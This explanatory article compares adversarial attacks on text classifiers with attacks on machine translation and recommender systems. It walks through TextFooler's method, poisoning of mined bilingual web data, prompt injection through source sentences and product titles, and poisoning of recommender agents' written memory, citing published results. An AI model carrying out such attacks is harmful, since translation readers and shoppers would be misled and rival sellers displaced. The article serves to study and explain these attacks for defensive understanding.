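# Adversarial attacks on machine translation and recommender systems, and how they differ from attacks on classifiers

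## What is an adversarial attack on a text classifier?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning system's input, or to the data it learns from, that makes the system fail in a way the attacker wants. Research on such attacks grew quickly after Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a photograph. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) credits Jia and Liang with the first such attack on networks that process text. Much of the later work dealt with text classifiers, programs that sort writing into a few categories, such as spam and not spam. Machine translation systems and recommender systems (which pick the products, films or articles to show a user) can also take in text that an attacker wrote. They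 return a sentence or a ranked list instead of a category, but the vocabulary for attacks on them comes largely from work on classifiers.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library for testing language models, gives an example of an attack using a line from a film review. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labels "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but labels it negative with 100% confidence when "perfect" is replaced with "spotless".

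Behind each percentage stand two raw scores, one per label, known as logits. The classifier turns them into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. If a is the logit for positive and b the logit for negative, the probability of positive is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), so only the gap between the two logits matters. The logits in this table are invented, to fit the published percentages:

| Review | Logit for positive | Logit for negative | Label |
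|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect performance by the actor | 2.6 | −2.0 | positive, 99% |
| Spotless performance by the actor | −2.5 | 3.1 | negative, 99.6%, or 100% after rounding |

A person reads the same praise in both lines. The second line is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail without changing what it means to a human reader.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a specific output chosen by the attacker. The two are the same when a classifier has only two labels, because there is only one wrong label to choose. If a classifier sorts news into four topics, an untargeted attack on a sports report succeeds if the classifier labels it world news, business or science, but an attacker who wants it labeled business succeeds only with that label.

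Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would change each logit. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's output, which is sometimes a probability for every label and sometimes just the predicted label.

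Finally, attacks differ in timing. A test-time attack alters the input to a trained model, as in the film review. Poisoning plants false examples in the training data. An attacker who added hundreds of reviews that pair "spotless" with a negative label could teach a classifier the same mistake during training, without altering the review it later gets wrong.

### Why text is harder to perturb than an image

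An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change all of them slightly. Attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel by at most a small amount ε. If ε is small enough, people can't see the difference, so the picture clearly still shows the same thing.

Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change them by arbitrarily small amounts. A neural network represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that places it near words with similar uses. A white-box attacker can calculate which direction to move that embedding, but as Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey, the resulting point usually doesn't correspond to any word. An attacker who wants readable text must choose from existing words, and can at best use the gradient to guess which of them will do the most damage.

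A reader can also see the change, such as "spotless" in place of "perfect", so an attack on text has to preserve the meaning rather than rely on going unseen. Changes in meaning can't be measured the way changes in pixel values can. One badly chosen word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and if a person would then change the label too, the classifier is right to change it.

The remaining task is to search through combinations of substitutes. A 20-word review with 50 possible substitutes for each word has 51²⁰ versions, or about 10³⁴, so an attacker can try only a tiny fraction of them.

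### The four parts of a text attack

Morris and colleagues noticed that published attacks with different names share most of their parts, and they described 16 attacks in terms of four components. The most useful example is TextFooler, a black-box attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin and colleagues, 2019).

| Part | Its job | In TextFooler | In other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Decides from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded | Any label other than the original one | One chosen label; a translation that shares no words with the original translation |
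| Constraints | Rule out changes that go too far | Close word meaning, same part of speech, similar sentence meaning | A cap on the number of changed words; a grammar checker |
| Transformation | Produces candidate changes | Swap a word for a near neighbour in an embedding space | Typos; letters that look alike; words that a language model proposes |
| Search method | Decides which candidates to try, and in what order | Most important word first, best substitute at each step | Beam search; genetic algorithms |

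TextFooler needs only the label and confidence scores that the classifier returns. To find out which words matter, it first deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text and records how far the score of the original label drops. The importance of word w in text X with label Y is F(X) − F(X without w), where F is the classifier's score for Y. If the deletion flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score. In the film review, deleting "perfect" might lower the positive score from 0.99 to 0.60 and deleting "actor" only to 0.98 (invented figures again), so "perfect" ranks first. TextFooler excludes stop words such as "by" and "the" because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

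The attack then works down the list, starting with the top word. It collects up to 50 substitutes for that word from a set of embeddings that other researchers had tuned to place synonyms, not merely related words, close together. Each substitute must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. TextFooler discards substitutes with a different part of speech. It puts each remaining substitute into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the old one using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns sentences into embeddings. It then discards new sentences whose similarity to the old one is below a preset threshold.

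The remaining substitutes are the candidates. If any of them change the label, TextFooler keeps the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the original label's score the most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the word list without changing the label.

Jin and colleagues tested this on samples of 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. On single-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with about one word in six changed and an average of 166 queries per review. On longer reviews, which averaged 215 words, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6% of the words changed. Most of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words. When they swapped the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%. Removing the sentence-similarity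 check made much less difference, lowering accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%, though the altered texts were less similar to the originals.

Those figures depend on the assumption that the altered reviews kept their original meaning. Human judges checked 100 of them, made against an older type of network than BERT, and gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, agreement was 85%. So some of the counted successes are probably cases where the meaning had changed and a different answer was justified. Jin and colleagues describe typical failures. In one, "shows" became "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. In another, "kid" became "girl", which is harmless in a film review but changes the answer when the task is to judge whether the sentence follows from one about a kid.

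Recent language-model classifiers remain easy to fool, at least the smaller ones used in most tests. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), most of the successful attacks on BERT, its successor RoBERTa and an older recurrent network changed a single word. Teams in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition in spotting machine-written text, had the attackers' code but still struggled with synonym swaps and paraphrases. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) applies word substitution to large language models. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports complete resistance, but this deserves little weight because the result for RoBERTa rests on seven attacked texts.

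### How a translation model produces a sentence

Only one of TextFooler's four parts, the goal function, involves labels. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing it is enough to direct the attack at a translation model, for instance with the goal of changing every word of the output. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, used the same four parts against recommenders, with the goal of raising an item's average score across users. The meaning of such goals depends on how these systems produce their output.

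A neural translation model writes its sentence from left to right. At each step it works much like a classifier whose labels are all the words in its vocabulary: it computes a logit for every word and converts the logits into probabilities. (Modern systems use pieces of words, which changes nothing here.) The probability of a whole translation is the product of the steps,

P(translation | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × P(word 3 | source, words 1 and 2) × …

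and so on up to a marker that ends the sentence. Each factor depends on the words before it, so an altered source word that changes an early choice can carry the rest of the sentence with it. A film-review classifier has two possible outputs, and here the number of possible sentences is practically unlimited.

No computer can score every possible sequence of words. Always choosing the most likely next word is fast, but it can miss a more likely sequence. In an invented example, a model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "an" 0.4. The best continuation has a probability of 0.4 after "the" and 0.9 after "an". The fast method chooses "the" and ends with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, although starting with "an" would have given 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

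Beam search avoids this by keeping several unfinished translations at once. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) describes a version that keeps a fixed number B of them, extends each with every word in the vocabulary, and discards all but the B most likely results. A translation that reaches the end marker leaves the beam and joins the finished candidates. In that paper's experiments, a beam of two gave most of the benefit. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, describes a drawback of wider beams. Each additional word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, which favors short sentences, and a more thorough search finds more of them.

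### How BLEU and chrF score a translation

A classifier's answer is right or wrong, whereas a sentence has many acceptable translations. Researchers usually score a machine translation by its overlap with a human translator's version.

For each sequence length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. It combines the four shares in a geometric mean and penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. If the reference is "the actor gave a perfect performance" and the output has "spotless" instead of "perfect", five of six single words match, three of five pairs, two of four triples and one of three four-word sequences. The fourth root of 5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3 is 0.54, so BLEU is 54 out of 100. An output with "terrible" in that position also scores 54. This makes BLEU awkward for studying attacks, because a harmless synonym and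 a reversal of meaning can get the same score.

BLEU scores also vary with the settings used to compute them. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between commonly used settings, mostly because they split and normalize the reference text differently. Differences of this size could account for a one-point gap between attacks reported in separate papers, but not for a 20-point drop under attack.

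chrF counts characters. It compares runs of up to six characters, so "performances" earns most of the credit for "performance", where BLEU would give the single word none. It combines precision P, the share of the output's runs that appear in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's runs that appear in the output:

chrF = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

β is usually set to 2, which gives recall twice the importance of precision (*Anticipation-Free Training for Simultaneous Machine Translation*, 2022), so an output that omits half the sentence scores much lower. Neither score measures meaning, and some recent work gives them less prominence. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) puts chrF in an appendix and relies on TER as a proxy for the effort of correcting a translation and COMET as a proxy for human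 judgment.

### How a recommender fills its list

A recommender estimates how likely each user is to buy, watch or click on each item, and shows the user the K items with the highest scores. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, K is 50 by default, and an item's exposure is the share of users whose top-K list includes it.

For an attacker, the cutoff at K is something like the boundary between two labels. In an invented example with K = 50, the item in 50th place scores 0.415 and another item scores 0.412. Raising the second item's score by 0.004 puts it on the list, while the same increase for an item in 3,000th place would probably have no effect that a user could see. Unlike a label boundary, the cutoff score is different for each user and changes when other items' scores change.

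Which attacks are possible depends on how the system computes the score. The older design identifies each item only by a number. In training, the system learns an embedding for each item number from the record of who bought or rated what, and the score measures how well a user's embedding matches an item's. The system doesn't use the item's title, so rewriting the title can't change the score. To raise an item's score, an attacker has to change the record, typically by injecting fake users with invented ratings. This is called a shilling attack, and it is a form of poisoning.

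A text-aware recommender uses titles, descriptions or reviews. *RecGPT* (2025) derives each item's representation from its text alone, so a product nobody has bought yet can be recommended immediately, without retraining. Some systems give a language model a plain-language prompt that lists the titles a user rated highly and have it predict whether the user would enjoy another title, while others combine text with numbers.

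Operators also use text because it can improve accuracy. *Text Is All You Need* (2023) compared designs on six datasets. Among the existing systems, those that combined item numbers with text generally did best, and the paper's own text-only model, Recformer, beat them on nearly every measure. But when a system bases its scores on titles, whoever writes the titles can influence the scores, so a seller can try a test-time attack by rewording a product page.

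## Where can an attacker's text enter a translation system or a recommender?

Rewording a product page is one of several ways an attacker can get text into a recommender, and translation systems also have several entry points. The attacker's options at each one depend on who writes the text and when the system processes it. Some text arrives with a user's request, and some has been in the training data for months.

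### Text that reaches a translation system

An attacker can most directly reach a translation system through the text that a user wants translated. If the user wrote that text, as with a letter to a landlord abroad, there is usually no attacker. Often, though, it was written by a stranger, as with a foreign news article or a message from an overseas seller, and the user can't read the original. A malicious stranger controls every word of the source text and can use it to carry out a test-time attack. The damage is limited to people who have that text translated.

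Anyone with a website can also try to influence what a translation model learns. Developers train these models on pairs of sentences that are translations of each other, and they collect many of the pairs from bilingual websites. *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker's text can get into this data. First, a crawler saves the pages. Common Crawl, a web archive that developers often use as a source of pages, includes self-published blogs. A program called a parallel data miner then finds pages that seem to be translations of each other and matches their sentences. The miner discards pairs that look like bad translations, but it doesn't check for malicious content.

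To test the miner, Xu and colleagues downloaded German and English news pages from the UN refugee agency and inserted sentence pairs in which they had deliberately mistranslated one phrase. Among pairs of 20 to 30 words, the miner accepted 47.9%, compared with 55.5% when the same pairs were translated correctly. The test started from pages already downloaded, so it doesn't show how often a crawler would pick up an attacker's site. Planting such pairs is poisoning, and it can affect everyone who later translates a sentence containing the phrase.

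Developers can also train on text that exists in only one language. In back-translation, they take sentences in the output language, use a second model to translate them into the source language, and train on the resulting pairs. An attacker would only have to publish the output-language sentences, but would have less control over the source-language ones, because the second model generates them. Xu and colleagues mention such data and leave attacks on it to future work.

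When a general language model does the translating, the system inserts the user's sentence into a fixed prompt template and submits the result to the model. The operator writes the template, which contains an instruction to translate and sometimes a few example translations. An attacker can't edit the template, but can write a source sentence that the model obeys as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) describe this setup in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* and test inputs designed to make the system answer a question instead of translating it. Some of these inputs imitate the layout of a prompt, so that the operator's instruction would seem to cover only the first part of the input.

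### Text that reaches a recommender

Recommenders built on language models also combine an operator's instruction with text from outside. *TALLRec* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the format with an instruction to translate from English into Chinese, followed by a short sentence. It then uses the same format for recommendation, with an example in which the model has to predict whether a user who liked *The Godfather* and disliked *Star Wars* will enjoy *Iron Man*, and the correct answer is "No."

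In a recommender, sellers and publishers write the items' titles and descriptions. The system processes this text when it scores an item, or earlier if it stores a representation of each item, so an edit can take effect without retraining and can affect every user to whom the system might show the item. If the operator also trains on the text, a seller can try to poison the model. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that plant a trigger in descriptions during training, after which the model recommends items containing the trigger regardless of a user's preferences.

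An attacker can enter text into a recommender by posing as a customer and writing reviews. In *Recommendation as Language Processing (RLP)*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a recommender called P5 on several tasks at once, including predicting a star rating from a review's text and shortening a review into a headline. In such a system, a fake review becomes a training example, and it may affect more than the product it discusses.

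In a user's history, the user chooses the items and the sellers write the titles, so no one person writes the whole text. If the operator builds histories from current titles, a seller who rewords a title also changes the history of everyone who has already bought that item.

Some recent recommenders also keep a written memory. *Virus Cascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a language model writes notes about each user's preferences, and sometimes about each item, and revises them after each interaction. A claim that an attacker puts in a product description can end up in these notes, even though the attacker doesn't write them, and can then influence recommendations to users who never had any contact with the attacker.

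Wang and colleagues distinguish recommenders in which a language model makes the recommendations from those in which it has a supporting role, such as converting descriptions into embeddings for a conventional recommender. A seller's wording can affect the ranking in either case, but prompt injection is mainly a concern where the model follows instructions.

### How four recommenders turn items and histories into text

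For their attacks on titles, Zhang and colleagues chose four recommenders that represent users and items in different ways. These are the formats in their experiments (P5 has many templates, and the table describes the one they give as an example):

| System | What represents the user | What represents the item | What the system computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recformer | Titles of past items | Its title, which the model encodes separately | Similarity between the user's history and each item |
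| P5 | A user number | Its title | Whether the item is a good choice for this user |
| TALLRec | Titles of highly rated items | Its title | "Yes" or "No" to whether the user would enjoy the item |
| CoLLM | Titles of highly rated items, plus a numerical feature | Its title, plus a numerical feature | "Yes" or "No" to whether the user would enjoy the item |

For the last three, the predicted probability that the user wants the item serves as its score.

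Recformer's original design, described in *Text Is All You Need*, represents each item as a string of attribute names and values, such as a title, a brand and a color. It represents a user as a sequence of these strings, with the most recent item first. The model computes one embedding for the user's whole history and one for each item. It computes the item embeddings in advance, so a changed title takes effect only when the operator encodes that item again.

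P5, a recommender by Geng and colleagues, treats even identification numbers as text. It splits the label for item 7391 into four pieces and adds an embedding to mark them as parts of one word. Its templates can identify an item by its number or by descriptive information such as its title, so a seller's wording matters only in templates that use the descriptive information.

CoLLM (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) relies on text the least. Two products with similar descriptions can appeal to different customers, which a model that sees only the descriptions would miss. The researchers therefore train a conventional recommender on records of which users interacted with which items. A small network converts the recommender's user and item embeddings into the form that the language model uses for words, and the results fill two slots in the prompt. Editing an item's title leaves these slots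 unchanged but can still affect the prediction. When the attackers reworded titles in a dataset of sports products, CoLLM's average predicted probability for those items rose from 0.58 to 0.66.

### What a seller controls

The attacker of a text classifier usually controls the whole input. A spammer writes the entire message, and if one version gets past the filter, the attack on that message has succeeded. A seller controls one field of a much longer input, and the other fields are different for every user. In the attack study's notation, slightly simplified, the input for user u and item i is

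P(u, i) = [history of u, title of i, ID of u, ID of i]

where the two IDs are optional. If f is the recommender's scoring function, the seller is looking for the new title t′ that maximizes

the average over users u of f([history of u, t′, ID of u, ID of i]).

In an invented example, an item scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for three users, an average of 0.30. One new title raises the first score to 0.8 but lowers the others to 0.1, for an average of 0.33. Another raises each score by 0.1, for an average of 0.40. A seller targeting only the first user would choose the first title, but the second produces a higher average. The best title has to work with many different user histories, none of which the seller can see.

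The experiments made this easier than it would be for a real seller. The attack judged each candidate title by averaging scores over a random 10% of users, which is about 3,560 scores per title for the sports dataset's 35,598 users. A marketplace wouldn't normally give sellers those scores, and the study acknowledges that large commercial systems are hard to query. Hao and colleagues assume an attacker closer to a real seller, who can edit the product's description, subject to the platform's review, and run a small number of fake accounts. This attacker sees public pages and the recommendations shown to those accounts, but no prompts, memories or model parameters.

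Rival sellers' text can also affect an item's ranking. TALLRec and CoLLM score each item separately, so a competitor's new title can't change another item's score, though it can push that item down the ranking. Other systems put several candidates in the same prompt, as some of P5's templates do. In the agent systems that Hao and colleagues study, the ranking depends on the user's memory and on the text about every candidate, so a competitor's description can change how the model responds to the seller's own. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that language models favor items near the start of the list, and the seller doesn't control that order.

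Someone who poisons a translation model faces a similar problem, because they choose the phrase to mistranslate but other people write the sentences it appears in. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the attack turned "help refugees" into "stop refugees" both in a question about Turkey and in a report on aid for people from the Central African Republic.

### Who is deceived

Recipients can often recognize spam that gets past a filter, but a mistranslation is harder for a reader to recognize. The German question about Turkey asked what the EU was doing to help refugees, and the English translation asked what it was doing to stop them. The English is fluent, and a reader who knows no German can't compare it with the original. They could try a second translation service, but they would need a reason to doubt the first. Testing the system on other sentences might not give them one, because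 it still correctly translated a sentence about refugees' human rights and another about helping immigrants.

A shopper can read the reworded title and might notice if it is clumsy. But a list has only K places, so every item that an attack adds pushes another off, and the shopper can't see which product was displaced. That product's seller may notice only a fall in sales.

The table lists each place where text enters, with the kind of attack it allows.

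| Interface | Who writes the text | When the system processes it | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation** | | | |
| Source sentence | The user, or a stranger whose text the user wants to read | At each translation | Test-time attack, including prompt injection if a language model translates |
| Bilingual web pages | Anyone who can publish a website | During training | Poisoning |
| Single-language text | Anyone whose text the developers collect | During training | Poisoning |
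| Prompt around the sentence | The operator | At each translation | Prompt injection through the source sentence |
| **Recommendation** | | | |
| Title or description | The seller or publisher | When the system scores or encodes the item, and sometimes during training | Test-time attack, including prompt injection; poisoning if the operator trains on the text |
| Review | Customers, real or fake | During training, and in some systems when scoring | Poisoning; test-time attack if the system uses reviews when scoring |
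| User's history | Sellers, through the titles of items the user chose | When the system scores items for that user | Test-time attack through the titles of past items |
| Prompt template | The operator | At each recommendation | Prompt injection through a title, description or review |
| Agent's memory | The recommender's own language model | At each later recommendation | Test-time attack with lasting effects, through descriptions and fake accounts |

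## Why is success more than a wrong label?

An attacker who can get text into a translation system or a recommender has more to decide than someone attacking a classifier. An attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails on each text. For a classifier f and a text with the correct label y, an altered version x′ succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y, or if f(x′) = t when the attacker wants a particular label t.

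Translations can be wrong to different degrees, so an untargeted attacker who wants f(x′) to be a worse translation has to choose a measure of quality and decide how large a drop counts as success. A targeted attacker usually wants a particular word to appear in the translation, rather than a whole sentence. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) looked for small changes to English sentences that would put a target keyword, such as the French or German word for "war", anywhere in the translation.

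A seller who attacks a recommender wants to raise an item's exposure or its average score across all users, so one user's result can't show whether the attack worked.

| | Classifier | Translation system | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted aim | Any wrong label | A worse translation | Worse lists for users in general |
| Targeted aim | One chosen label | A translation with, or without, a chosen word | A higher or lower rank for one item |
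| Usual measure | Share of inputs with a changed label | Drop in BLEU or chrF; share of translations with the keyword | Average score over users; exposure; position in the list |

Raising an item's rank is called promotion. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) studies promotion in the kind of ranking models that search engines use to sort passages by relevance to a query. It counts an attack as successful if rank(d′) < rank(d), where d is the original passage, d′ is the altered one, and rank 1 is the top. A move from 1,000th place to 999th meets this condition, but no reader would notice it, so the paper also reports how many passages reached the top ten. Almost 96% of those that started between 51st and 100th place did, as did 65% of those that started between 996th and 1,000th.

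Demotion is the opposite aim, and a seller can demote a rival's item by promoting other products. An item in 46th place drops off a 50-item list if five products ranked below it overtake it.

An attacker might also want to make a recommender worse for everyone, perhaps to drive customers away from a competing platform. A seller wants to avoid this, because a visible loss of quality could expose the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore tracked Recformer's overall accuracy, using a score that is higher when the item a user chose appears nearer the top of the list. On the sports dataset, the score was 0.0078 both before and after TextFooler altered the titles of a tenth of the items. This result suits a seller, but the same attack would have failed if the goal had been to make the recommender worse for everyone.

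### How many outputs are possible?

A translation model with a vocabulary of 30,000 words could produce 30,000²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹, sequences of 20 words, although most of them are nonsense. A recommender that picks an ordered top-10 list from 10,000 items has 10,000 × 9,999 × … × 9,991, or about 10⁴⁰, possible lists.

| | Four-topic classifier | 20-word translation | Top-10 list |
|---|---|---|---|
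| Possible outputs | 4 | 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ | 10⁴⁰ |
| Outputs that differ from the original | 3 | All but one | All but one |
| Outputs with one chosen label, word or item | 1 | 2.3 × 10⁸⁶, or 1 in 1,500 | 10³⁷, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Outputs that match a chosen output exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If any change to the output counts as success, attacking a translation model is trivial. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2020), a study of translation and summarization models, leaves out untargeted attacks for this reason. Replacing "the" with "a" in the output would count, and the paper cites an earlier attack that changed 98.8% of translations by altering a single word of the source. It sets a stricter goal that requires the new output to differ from the old one at every position. A harmless change can still meet this goal, so meeting it does not show that the new translation is wrong. If the output changes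 from "a child is swimming" to "now a child is swimming", every word moves one place and no position matches.

Forcing one exact sentence is at the other extreme. Cheng and colleagues argue that if every sequence counts as a label, the chosen one occupies a "nearly zero volume in search space". Counting the inputs supports this. If an attacker may replace up to three words of a 20-word source sentence, with 50 possible substitutes for each, the sentence has about 1.4 × 10⁸ versions. A model that always gives the same translation for the same text can produce at most that many translations. It therefore cannot be made to produce nearly all of the 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ sequences, including almost any that the attacker picks in advance.

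Keywords are much easier to hit. Cheng and colleagues attacked an English-to-German model on 500 short sentences, with an average length of 11.5 words, and chose German keywords at random:

| Keywords required | Success rate | Average number of source words changed | Share of 20-word sequences with all the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.8 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 2 | 91.0% | 4.0 | 1 in 2.4 million |
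| 3 | 69.6% | 5.3 | 1 in 3.9 billion |

The last column uses the invented vocabulary of 30,000 words. From one keyword to three, the share of suitable sequences shrinks by a factor of more than two million, but the success rate falls by less than a third. So the number of outputs is a poor guide to how hard an attack is. The attacker can exploit associations that the model has learned, rather than drawing sentences at random. In the summarization examples, Cheng and colleagues noticed that the words their attack inserted had appeared alongside the target keyword in the training data. The damage to the source does rise steeply, and with three keywords the attack changed almost half of its words.

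### How a list can change when no label does

Suppose a recommender shows an item in a user's list if the item scores above 0.60 for that user. An attacker edits its title, which raises the item's score by 0.05 for each of three users. Someone also treats the system as a yes/no classifier, with "yes" for any score above 0.5.

| User | Score before | Score after | Yes/no label | On the user's list |
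|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | no, before and after | no, before and after |
| B | 0.54 | 0.59 | yes, before and after | no, before and after |
| C | 0.58 | 0.63 | yes, before and after | no before, yes after |

No label changes, so by a classifier's standard the attack has failed completely. But the item's exposure has risen from zero to one third.

A different edit might add 0.15 to user A's score and nothing to the others. The average score rises by 0.05, as before, and A's label changes from "no" to "yes", but the item still isn't on anyone's list. An edit that added 0.07 for B and 0.03 for C would raise the average by only 0.033 and put the item on two of the three lists. An attacker who maximizes the average score would therefore reject the edit that brings the most exposure.

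Zhang and colleagues could measure exposure directly only for Recformer, which can rank every item for every user. For the other three systems, they used the average predicted probability, which shows whether the attack moves scores in the intended direction but not how many more people would see the product.

### Are these classifications after all?

One could argue that both tasks are forms of classification. A translation model picks one word at a time from a fixed vocabulary, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues write that such models "act like a classifier for all the tokens in the translation". The recommenders TALLRec and CoLLM output only "yes" or "no".

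Attackers can reuse methods for attacking classifiers. For example, to insert a keyword into a translation, Sadrizadeh and colleagues find the position where the keyword's logit is closest to the highest logit. They then use gradients to change the source text so that the keyword becomes more likely there, just as an attacker would raise the logit of a chosen label in a classifier.

But the model's word choices aren't independent. Suppose an edit to the source makes "attack" the most likely fourth word after "the troops will". If the same edit changes the third word from "will" to "have", the model has to continue "the troops have", and "attack" may no longer be likely. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025), a paper on models that write text about images, describes the general problem. An attack typically computes its objective from a single pass through the model, but in real use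 each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the attack may not have the computed effect.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues deal with this by choosing the best position for the keyword again after every change to the source. When they fixed the position in advance, which makes the task most like attacking an ordinary classifier, the success rate dropped sharply. A translation attacker doesn't normally care where the keyword appears, and this freedom makes the attack easier.

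A yes/no recommender's probability of "yes" is a classifier output, and an attacker can try to raise it with a tool such as TextFooler, but counting changed labels is still the wrong way to measure success. On the sports dataset, TextFooler raised TALLRec's average probability of "yes" for the target items from 0.040 to 0.109. At that average, at most 22% of the individual predictions can have reached 0.5, so most answers were still "no". Zhang and colleagues report the change as an improvement of 173.5%. However, they had set the threshold for a successful attack at a rise of 0.15, and the average item gained less than half of that. The same result looks like a failure, a partial success or a large gain depending on the measure, and none of these figures measures whether the items would have made it onto a recommendation list.

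The yes/no view also leaves out competition between items. In the example with three users, if rival sellers' edits add 0.05 to the scores of the items at the cut-off, the cut-off rises to 0.65 and the target item drops off user C's list again. All the sellers have raised their items' scores, but the target item's seller has gained nothing. Spammers don't compete in this way, because getting one message past a filter doesn't cause another to be blocked.

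### Are sequence models harder to attack?

Cheng and colleagues go further and claim that sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one sequence into another, are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers. They give two reasons. The input is discrete, so people can see the changes, and the number of possible outputs is almost infinite. But moving from image classifiers to translation models changes both the input and the output, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. Text classifiers and speech recognition systems help to separate the two:

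| | Few possible outputs | Very many possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Input an attacker can change in tiny steps** | Image classifier | Speech recognition |
| **Input made of words** | Text classifier | Translation |

Speech recognition is the important case because there are about as many possible transcripts as possible translations. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) shows that a small change to any recording can make a speech recognition network transcribe it as any chosen phrase. The paper quotes earlier researchers who thought targeted attacks on speech were much more challenging than attacks on vision systems. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) achieved a 100% success rate with full sentences of their choice. They hid the changes behind louder sounds in the recording, and a study with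 human listeners confirmed that the changes were effectively imperceptible.

A huge output space alone therefore doesn't protect a system, and the number of possible inputs suggests why. A five-second recording at 16,000 samples per second consists of 80,000 numbers. If an attacker may only move each number up or down by one small fixed amount, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰, versions of the recording. This doesn't prove that every transcript is reachable, but the attacker no longer has too few inputs, as they did in the example with 1.4 × 10⁸ versions of a sentence.

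A text classifier is a fairer comparison for a translation model, and the evidence doesn't show a clear advantage. TextFooler fooled BERT on most short film reviews by changing about one word in six. Cheng and colleagues' single-keyword attack changed roughly the same share of words and always succeeded. But the two attacks differ in that Cheng and colleagues had access to the model's gradients, which TextFooler doesn't need, and TextFooler limits changes in meaning more strictly.

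A low success rate also doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the attack may just have been weak. Cheng and colleagues concluded that a transformer, a newer translation model, was more robust because their single-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate against it. Sadrizadeh and colleagues later ran the same attack on a transformer that translates English into German, with "Krieg" (war) as the keyword, and it succeeded on 27% of sentences. Sadrizadeh and colleagues' own attack succeeded on 84% with the same model and keyword.

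An attacker can rarely force a translation model to produce one exact sentence. This offers users little protection, since one wrong word is often enough to change the meaning. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a German sentence that says a policeman is helping protesters. Changing "hilft" to "verhaftet" makes it say that he is arresting them.

### Attacks on the length of the output

An attacker can also benefit from a translation that isn't wrong. Each additional word requires more computation, so an attack that makes the end marker less likely lengthens the output and raises the bill for whoever runs the model. In a simplified example where the model stops with probability p after each word, the average length is 1/p, so lowering p from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the average from 20 words to 200.

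NMTSloth, an attack from 2022, slowed translation models. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that changing a single character or token (a word or piece of a word) increased processing time on the main processor by 85% to 3,153% across three public systems. On a mobile device, the altered inputs used more than 30 times as much battery as normal inputs. The attack was possible because operators set generous limits on output length. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 allowed outputs of at least 500 tokens, so a translation that should take 20 tokens could grow 25-fold before the system cut it off.

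Some attacks leave the answer correct. *DRAINCODE* (2026) describes an attack on language models that write code using retrieved documents. The attack planted text in those documents, which made the outputs 3 to 10 times longer while the code kept 95–99% of its functional accuracy. It would barely affect the results of an evaluation that checked only whether the answers were right. The survey makes the same criticism of monitoring systems that track only output quality.

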